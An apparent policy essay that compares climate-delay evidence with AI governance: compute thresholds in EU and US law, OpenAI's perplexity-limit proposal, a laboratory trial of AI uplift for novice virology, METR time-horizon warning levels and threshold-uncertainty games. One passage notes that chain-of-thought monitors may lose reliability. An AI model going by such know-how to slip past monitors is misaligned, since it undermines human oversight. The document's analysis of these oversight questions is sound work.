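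Nobody has measured well what share of prevention effort planning for a missed limit displaces. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, summarises a set of case studies. Danish climate policy gives a surprisingly large role to biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil. This allows intensive livestock farming to continue. EU rules let countries use carbon absorbed by land and forests to offset emissions from transport. In Switzerland, people who had heard warnings that carbon removal could deter emissions cuts tended to reply only that "we need all the options". None of this requires anyone to intend delay. But several of the studies identify a risk of deterrence without measuring any resulting emissions, and all of them are from Europe.

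Many economists see the same substitution as an advantage. In *The Economics of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, Edenhofer, Franks and colleagues (2024) argue that removal lowers the total cost by giving governments more choice about when, where and in which industries to act, and makes it possible to return to a temperature target after overshoot. Their argument holds if the removal arrives. Refusing to plan for removal is also risky. C2G's *Carbon Removal* points out that decades of delay have probably made large-scale removal necessary already, and UNEP's best remaining pathway depends on it.

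### Carbon capture at COP31

Companies that profit from delay have the clearest motive to exaggerate a remedy. In one case that Markusson and colleagues discuss, petrochemical companies describe carbon filtered from the air as a future raw material for plastics, which lets them avoid planning to use less oil.

Campaigners saw the same tactic at COP31, where the draft agreement set a target of capturing billions of tonnes of carbon by 2035. Down To Earth reported that the Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, said fossil-fuel companies could use this target to justify producing more gas while claiming to meet climate goals. The network also pointed to the hundreds of carbon-capture lobbyists at the conference.

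The draft did include a safeguard, saying that carbon removal should complement deep emissions cuts, not replace or delay them. But it set a quantity and a date only for carbon capture, not for the end of fossil fuels. Markusson, in *Beyond 'doing both'*, criticises this kind of assurance. Advocates of removal often say that the world needs "to do both" without explaining what that means or how to do it, and he thinks they should say plainly that removal can play only a fairly minor part compared with cuts.

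It is harder to show that the prospect of capture kept fossil fuels out of the text. Saudi Arabia and Russia would very likely have resisted a phase-out anyway, and the presence of lobbyists does not prove that they influenced the text. The goal probably made the omission easier to defend. That claim is weaker than the campaigners', but it is still a good reason to keep such goals separate from the commitment to cut emissions.

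### When preparation makes a danger credible

Preparation can also strengthen prevention. When a council tells residents where a sea wall will go and how much it will add to their taxes, it shows them that it expects the sea to rise. *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* sets out the rival predictions that discussing adaptation may make climate change seem manageable, or that the cost of adaptation may make people more willing to pay for prevention.

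Merk's experiment offers some support for the hopeful prediction, but greater alarm about the climate did not explain the extra offsets, since people whose alarm had not changed also bought more. The researchers suspect that people were trying to make geoengineering less likely. If so, a remedy encourages prevention only when people strongly dislike it, and plans for a sea wall probably would not have the same effect.

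Testing a remedy can also remove false confidence in it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* gives the example of adding iron to the ocean to help it absorb carbon. Critics feared that field research would create a moral hazard, but more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether the method worked, and policymakers lost interest. This is a single case, chosen to support an argument, and a remedy that did well in trials might have had the effect that critics feared. Still, because nobody has seen an untested remedy fail, policymakers can rely on it for decades, as they have with large-scale carbon removal.

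### Does planning for a dangerous AI capability license its release?

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that society should prepare for harmful uses of AI as well as restrict which models exist and who can use them. They see this preparation as a complement to restrictions, which they expect to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

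But Bernardi and colleagues also say that adaptation can make publishing model weights less harmful, when the main alternative would be to restrict openness. Opponents of open-weight models could fairly object that this gives developers a justification for releasing them.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the spread of AI capabilities can be treated as fixed. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while "holding fixed" which capabilities exist and how they spread. That is a sensible way to compare two defences, but the fear about licensing is that developers will release more once they can point to the defences.

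Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better defences halve the harm from each attempted misuse. If a developer responds by publishing a model it would otherwise have withheld, and attempts triple, total harm rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). If attempts rise by only 50%, total harm falls by a quarter. The release would also give people something useful, which is why Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to enable wider access. So a licence is not wrong in itself, and may be worthwhile if the defences already work. If the defences are only planned, the release begins an unprotected period, much as a tonne of carbon emitted today against a promise of removal in 2060 warms the planet in the meantime.

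The evidence required before release should also depend on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access if hospitals turn out to be unready, but it cannot recall published weights. Publishing weights should therefore require much stronger evidence that the defences work.

Cybersecurity adds a complication that climate policy does not have, because the model that endangers software may also be the best tool for repairing it, as OpenAI argues. This is a good reason to give early access to people who maintain important software, but not to give everybody access at the same time. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders still have to write a repair and persuade people to install it.

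### From the public to a few companies

The experiments on public opinion are a poor guide to how AI developers would behave. Participants had at most €10 at stake, and most read for only a few minutes. A company deciding whether to release a model may stand to earn billions while strangers bear most of the risk, so its position is closer to that of the insured homeowner. Averages are also misleading for a group as small as the leading developers. Support for a policy falls only slightly if one voter in ten relaxes, but if one of five leading developers relaxes and publishes a dangerous model, everyone is exposed to it. The other four may then see less point in waiting.

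The research on governments and industries is less rigorous than experiments on voters, but it is a better guide to how AI companies might behave because it studies a modest number of powerful organisations with money or reputations at stake. It describes how a promised remedy can replace present restraint without anybody planning it. An AI company could do the same by treating next year's safeguards, or a government programme to protect hospitals, as a reason to release a model now. We cannot learn from experiments on voters how strongly companies respond to better public defences.

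The game with the timid policymakers also suggests the opposite risk, that officials might refuse to fund defences because they fear encouraging developers to release dangerous models. If thieves or less careful developers then spread the capability anyway, the public has neither the restrictions nor the defences.

### Keeping prevention and adaptation apart

Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, suggest that governments could largely keep carbon removal from discouraging emissions cuts by setting separate, simultaneous requirements for cuts and near-term removal. A combined target is risky because two countries could each promise net emissions of 10 units while one planned to cut less and rely more on removal.

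| Country | Emissions allowed | Removal promised | Net emissions if half the removal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Both plans look equally good under a net target. Separate targets of at most 20 units emitted and at least 10 removed would rule out Country B's plan, but they would also reduce the flexibility that Edenhofer and colleagues value in case removal turns out to be cheap and reliable. A government can keep some of that flexibility by relaxing the emissions limit only after the extra carbon is safely in storage.

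Separate budgets can do a similar job for adaptation. If flood defences and clean energy share a fund, every new flood wall takes money from prevention, and a finance minister can present spending on either as proof of action on both. Separate budgets make it obvious when one is growing at the expense of the other, although they don't create more money, and some projects, such as insulating homes against both heat and cold, belong in both.

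For AI, a government or developer could adapt the same idea in four rules:

1. *Set separate targets for restriction and defence.* One target might forbid publishing the weights of any model above a cyber threshold. Another might require 90% of hospitals to install urgent security fixes within a week. Meeting the hospital target would lead to a review of the restriction, and would not end it automatically.
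2. *Count only defences that work.* An outside examiner should test whether the hospitals really install the fixes. A budget or a signed contract is not enough.
3. *Let someone else judge whether society is ready.* A developer that will earn money from the release should supply evidence, but should not make the decision. Anthropic's promise to report gaps in its protections would help whoever does.
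4. *Keep the restriction if the defences are late.* A developer that wants to release its model then has a reason to help hospitals prepare. If the restriction ended on a fixed date whatever happened, the developer would lose nothing when the hospitals were not ready.

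## Can a compute threshold give warning in time?

A government that wants to restrict dangerous AI models has to identify them, preferably before developers finish building them. Before starting a training run, developers know roughly how much computing power it will need, so lawmakers in Europe and the United States have based thresholds on computing power.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

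Under the EU AI Act, a model that crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model should be exempt from the extra duties, and the Commission can apply them to a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

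Two American states, California and New York, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers above that threshold to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

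Nobody has found that models become dangerous at either number. In 2023, the 10²⁵ threshold singled out the largest models. When EU negotiators agreed the Act that December, only four models in the database of the research group Epoch AI exceeded it, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed a year later were divided on compute thresholds. Some liked that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it. Others expected developers to game the thresholds, or technical progress to make them useless. But the experts widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

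The Commission can change the EU figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and member governments then have three months to object, or six if either asks for longer. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised the state to be ready to replace the metric as well as update the number.

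### How quickly regulated models multiply

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had crossed 10²⁵ operations and two had crossed 10²⁶. To forecast how many would follow, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computing power, growing about fourfold a year, and estimated the share that developers would use to train models for release. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the running total of models, with 90% intervals in brackets.

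| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023. Every real count fell inside its interval, but they had built the method from those same years, which weakens this support. For the end of 2024, they estimated 23 models, and Epoch AI had counted 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

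The count of 30 models in mid-April 2025 is a fairer test of the forecast, though it covers only a few months. It was six more than at the end of 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, which was the median forecast. But all six had appeared within two months, and at that faster pace the total would have been about 55. Both figures are within the forecast's interval. Counting has since become harder because several leading developers do not publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it.

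Regulators may have to deal with fewer or more models than these totals. Some models are available only in China, where European and American rules don't apply. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, and the forecast leaves such companies out.

Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP has become routine, and the work of reviewing models is growing faster than the people who set the threshold may have expected. The median forecast is that 22 models crossed it in 2025 and 48 will cross it in 2028. If a proper review takes two people three months (an invented figure), the agency needs 11 reviewers for the 2025 models and 24 for the 2028 models. An agency that still has 11 in 2028 can review fewer than half of the models, or spend less than half as long on each. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky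 models, or remove some models from the rules altogether. Both options require someone to work out which models are less risky, and compute helps little with that once dozens of models have crossed the threshold.

### Why danger slips below a fixed threshold

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a later team can reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

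years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

| Yearly fall in compute required | Required after one year | Required after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

After that, a developer can build the dangerous model without crossing the EU's threshold. In California and New York, a developer can stay under the threshold almost immediately, because the capability first required exactly that much compute and the amount needed only falls.

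It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The data ended in 2023 and measured how well models predict text. Nobody knows whether the compute needed for other tasks, such as finding software flaws, falls at the same rate. A regulator should therefore allow for a threshold remaining useful for anywhere from about one year to four.

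Compute used after the main training run also weakens the link between a model's compute total and the danger it poses. Developers now improve a model considerably through reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. European and Californian rules count this compute towards the total. They do not count the compute customers use when they run the model, although a model that can reason at length, try many approaches and use other software may succeed at tasks it would fail in a single attempt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities sped up at around the time developers increased both reinforcement learning and compute at use. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because they increased together. One index, based on a test that gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

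Distillation is another way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains some of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one 5 × 10²⁴, the small one is below every legal threshold. The small model is usually weaker overall, but it may be nearly as good at the particular ability that worries a regulator.

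Climate policy has a steadier measure than compute. Higher temperatures cause harm directly, which large training runs do not. Compute is more like emissions, an input that people can count before the damage occurs. A carbon budget works because each tonne adds about the same warming. The effect of each unit of compute keeps changing, as though a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted next year would cause three times as much warming as a tonne emitted today.

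A compute threshold can give an agency months of warning that a developer is about to train a very large model. That is useful when new dangers appear first in the largest models, as they often have. But it gives no warning when a second developer builds a model with the same dangerous capability two years later using a tenth of the compute, and by then many more people may be able to do the same.

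### Raising, lowering or replacing the number

Raising the threshold tenfold every two years would solve the agency's problem by keeping the number of covered models at about 25. The median forecasts put 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, 24 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10²⁷ at the end of 2028. But if the compute required for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold over two years, so the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for a dangerous capability would grow 90-fold in that time.

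A threshold tied to the largest existing model rises as models grow, so it can also leave dangerous models uncovered. Kumar and Manning calculate that if the rules covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the record amount of compute, they would apply to 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer because bigger models exist. This kind of threshold would suit models that are dangerous only because they are ahead of all others. That is partly true in cybersecurity, where defenders with newer models may already have fixed the flaws that an older one can find.

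As dangerous models come to need less training compute, lowering the threshold keeps them covered, but it also covers many harmless models. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database listed 4 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 above 10²⁴ and 54 above 10²³. The database leaves out most obscure models, so lowering the threshold would have added more models than these counts show. A low threshold is tolerable only if developers who cross it have to do little, such as send the agency a short notice with some basic test results.

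Other criteria can make up for some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. Revenue, which California uses, indicates which companies can afford to comply, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. The number of users indicates how many people a fault could affect, but it is known only after release and doesn't reflect the risk from a model that is stolen or that misbehaves inside the company. Capability tests, if they work, measure the danger most directly.

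Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a threshold that adjusts itself, modelled on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. He multiplies three quantities for each model that a developer uses internally:

compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Effective compute generally means compute adjusted for training efficiency, which deals with the drift. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with an effective compute of 10²⁶, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 scores 10²⁵. A higher score would bring tighter network isolation, fewer permitted tools and more frequent audits. The controls would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising quickly. Officials could depart from the formula if they publicly explained why.

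This is better than waiting for a legislature, but the scores are flawed because Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If the leading systems became twice as autonomous and twice as widespread, the model in the example would score 0.25 and 0.1, and its compute at risk would fall to a quarter of its earlier value, although the model had not changed. Fixed scales would avoid this. The scheme is untested, and he offers it as a voluntary pilot.

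For now, the most workable arrangement is probably to set a fairly low compute threshold that carries light duties, use it to decide which models to test, and base heavier duties on the results. An agency could lower the threshold on a published schedule, say by half each year, and correct the schedule as estimates of efficiency improve. Even a threefold error in the threshold would then only mean testing some models needlessly or missing some borderline ones.

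### A limit based on how well models predict

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures something closer to the model itself than compute does. He publishes OpenAI's own figures as a first step and acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

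Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text or code it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity for its base models, and lower scores are better. Base models are models that have finished pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict a huge body of data. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.69 means 50%.

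Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared at various scores. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason step by step. Abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that OpenAI considers transformative appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

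He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, which they would have to define as a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning and which he expects to become less reliable. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the safety arguments for them. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* points out that the essay does not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

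Perplexity has one large advantage over compute because a limit based on it would not drift as pretraining becomes more efficient. A more efficient method improves the model's score even when compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

But a perplexity limit misses most of what happens after pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity in OpenAI's figures, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training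 and from reasoning models.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 700. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens averages 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 averages 0.56 and appears far more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a simple limit would penalise Anthropic in this way, since it uses more tokens per word. Dividing the total score by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens would fix that. Developers would still need a shared set of test data, because OpenAI's comes from its own code. Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 on that data for one of its models, but Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to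 use the test.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that even with a perfect measure, developers who stop at the limit can go on discovering better training methods. If the agreement collapses or a rival steals those methods, someone can quickly train a model far beyond the limit. He would rather cap the compute that companies may use, which would also slow the research. That would bring back a compute threshold, but to limit activity rather than to signal danger.

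The figures also suggest that any agreement would have to be reached quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores, leaving out an internal model. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The second line is fitted to less than a year of models, and thezvi reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

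If the faster rate is real, developers have little time. OpenAI's models began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76. Moving from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range, where he expects the next surprises, would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. In those five or six months, developers would have to agree on the limit, the measurement and the milestone. They would also need a working successor to today's monitors by the end of that period, or they would have to stop and wait for one.

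## Can anyone tell when an AI capability threshold has been crossed?

Compute and perplexity can help a regulator decide which models to examine, but someone still has to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability. A model's ability to help make biological weapons is a useful example, because developers set thresholds for it early and researchers have since tested it both in written exercises and in a laboratory.

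### From a threat model to a test

Testing begins with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to do harm and how. Anthropic's stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, are meant mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. The choice of test depends partly on the attacker. A state weapons programme already employs virologists and would gain little from a model that explains basic laboratory technique, whereas a beginner might gain a lot.

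An attacker also has to succeed at several steps, such as obtaining materials, producing the agent and releasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of four steps. The chance of completing all four is 6.25%. A model that made success at one step certain would double this to 12.5%, and the attacker would still probably fail. A developer that measures a large improvement at one step therefore needs to know how likely the attacker is to succeed at the others before it can judge the danger.

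The cheapest tests are sets of written questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already outperform experts on questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Although a poor score is good evidence that a model is safe in this respect, a high score is only weak evidence that it is dangerous, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Anthropic found that once models pass most of these quick tests, the results do little to show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

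### A trial with 153 beginners

The slower method is to put people in a laboratory and see whether AI helps them. Hong and colleagues did this between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus in gene therapy.

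The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

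The models may still have helped. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if we take the internet group's 6.6% as given, the true rate with AI could be from about 2% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, so they recruited too few people for the much lower rates they got. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

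The trial's other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had registered in advance.

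AI seems to have helped most on tasks where written instructions were enough. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker would have practised. But the researchers made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret, because they supplied a working laboratory, split the project into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

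The models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the participants began. The trial is fair evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it provides very little evidence about the models available when it was published.

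A developer cannot wait eight months to learn whether a new model has crossed a threshold. It could shorten the wait by keeping a laboratory ready and starting a new group of participants whenever a much stronger model appears, but the results would probably still come after it wanted to release the model. It therefore has to act on evidence that the model may be near the threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

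### How far below the threshold should the warning be?

An early-warning level is a lower score at which a developer begins to act because the real threshold may be near. It should leave enough time to finish the safeguards before models improve from the warning level to the threshold. If the score doubles at a steady rate, then:

warning level = threshold ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

The time needed includes the gap between one round of tests and the next, the testing itself and the work on the safeguards.

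METR's time horizon is a well-known measure that has grown in this way. It rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days when the trend is measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The table applies these doubling times to a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours.

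| Doubling time | Warning level if safeguards need 6 months | Warning level if safeguards need 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 21 hours | 11 hours |
| 131 days | 15 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days | 9.6 hours | 2.3 hours |

If a developer expects too slow a rate, its warning can come too late. A developer that needs a year to prepare safeguards, and that expects the slowest of the three rates, would set its warning at 11 hours. If the horizon then doubled every 89 days, models would reach 40 hours in about five and a half months, and the developer would lack adequate safeguards for the next six and a half months.

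Measurement error calls for an even wider margin. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone is often a factor of two in either direction. A model measured at 9.6 hours might therefore have a true time horizon of about 19 hours. To allow for this, a developer that needs six months and expects the fastest rate would halve its warning level to 4.8 hours.

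A low warning level will sometimes produce false alarms, and a developer that has responded to several may begin to ignore later warnings. As with a low compute threshold, the first response should therefore be modest. At the warning level, a developer might only test more often and start building the safeguards, saving more disruptive steps, such as delaying a release, for stronger evidence.

The latest models now exceed what METR's test can reliably measure. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a threshold were set at 40 hours, a model that METR could only place somewhere above 16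 might already have crossed it, or it might be four months away at the fastest rate or more than eight at the slowest.

These figures don't transfer directly to biology. METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and although it found similar exponential growth in other fields, the time horizons differed. The laboratory trial is a single measurement, so it can't show a trend. For biological weapons, the most practical early warning was probably when models began to pass the quick tests, which has already happened.

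### What the EU asks developers to forecast

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter, under which each signatory divides the risks into tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the developer has to explain its assumptions. Companies may also draw on joint forecasts. METR (2025) offers a template with a heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

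The Code therefore requires a forecast of when the threshold will be crossed. But it does not require each developer's framework to include the date by which the safeguards will be working. Officials need both dates to estimate how long the unprotected period will last, and requiring the second would add very little paperwork.

The Code's signatories must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. This helps the office plan, but a hospital can only use published forecasts to prepare. The Code's chairs wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. With that many forecasts, the AI Office could publish a combined range of dates for each risk without exposing any one company's plans.

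The forecasts would be hard to combine, however, because developers define their own tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares eight developers, lists separate frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Even the word "level" varies in meaning, since Anthropic used it for a set of safeguards and OpenAI uses it for a degree of dangerous ability.

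Developers must also build safety margins into their tiers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A cautious company may therefore forecast an earlier crossing than a careless one with an identical model. The AI Office would need companies to agree on at least one common tier, such as a particular score on a shared test, before it could average their forecast dates.

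### Why an uncertain line coordinates badly

Companies that might be willing to stop together also need to know where to stop. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem with games about avoiding a climate catastrophe. In a 2012 experiment, they found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not affect cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse.

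In one experiment, 500 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average, so each student had to buy about 15, including five expensive ones. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but they could break their pledges.

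An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 comes back. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 145 and 155. One more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip lowers the chance by only a twentieth and is worth €0.75. In general:

value of one more chip to its buyer = €15 ÷ width of the range

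The value equals the cost when the range is 15.8 chips wide. If the range is narrower, each player gains by buying a full share, provided the others do too. If it is wider, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to someone else, although the group would be better off if everyone bought them.

| Where the threshold lies | Value of one more chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe for certain | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
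|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15 (for the 150th) | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance. With an only slightly wider range of 140 to 160, all ten groups were sure to fail. Each version had only ten groups, but the drop was statistically clear and came where the theory predicted.

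Better information may arrive after people have begun to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with groups of six over ten rounds. At first, most groups knew only that they had to raise between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some learned that the figure was between $108 and $132, and others that it was between $84 and $156. The researchers then calculated how many groups would have raised enough if the figure had been $120, the midpoint of every range.

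| What the group knew | Groups that would have raised $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $84 to $156 from halfway | 40% |
| $108 to $132 from halfway | 70% |

The precise warning led groups to contribute significantly more in the second half, but with ten groups of each kind, the rise in successful groups from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups given this warning raised the full $132 needed to remove all risk, which works out to $22 of each player's $40.

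### Where the game stops resembling AI

Anthropic's experience partly fits the game, since uncertainty about its own thresholds weakened its case for joint action. But it still adopted ASL-3 safeguards on its own and considers the burden reasonable, much as many students kept buying cheap chips when the threshold was very uncertain. The expensive chips correspond to the hardest safeguards, which Anthropic does not expect to manage alone. One example is protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND described as "currently not possible".

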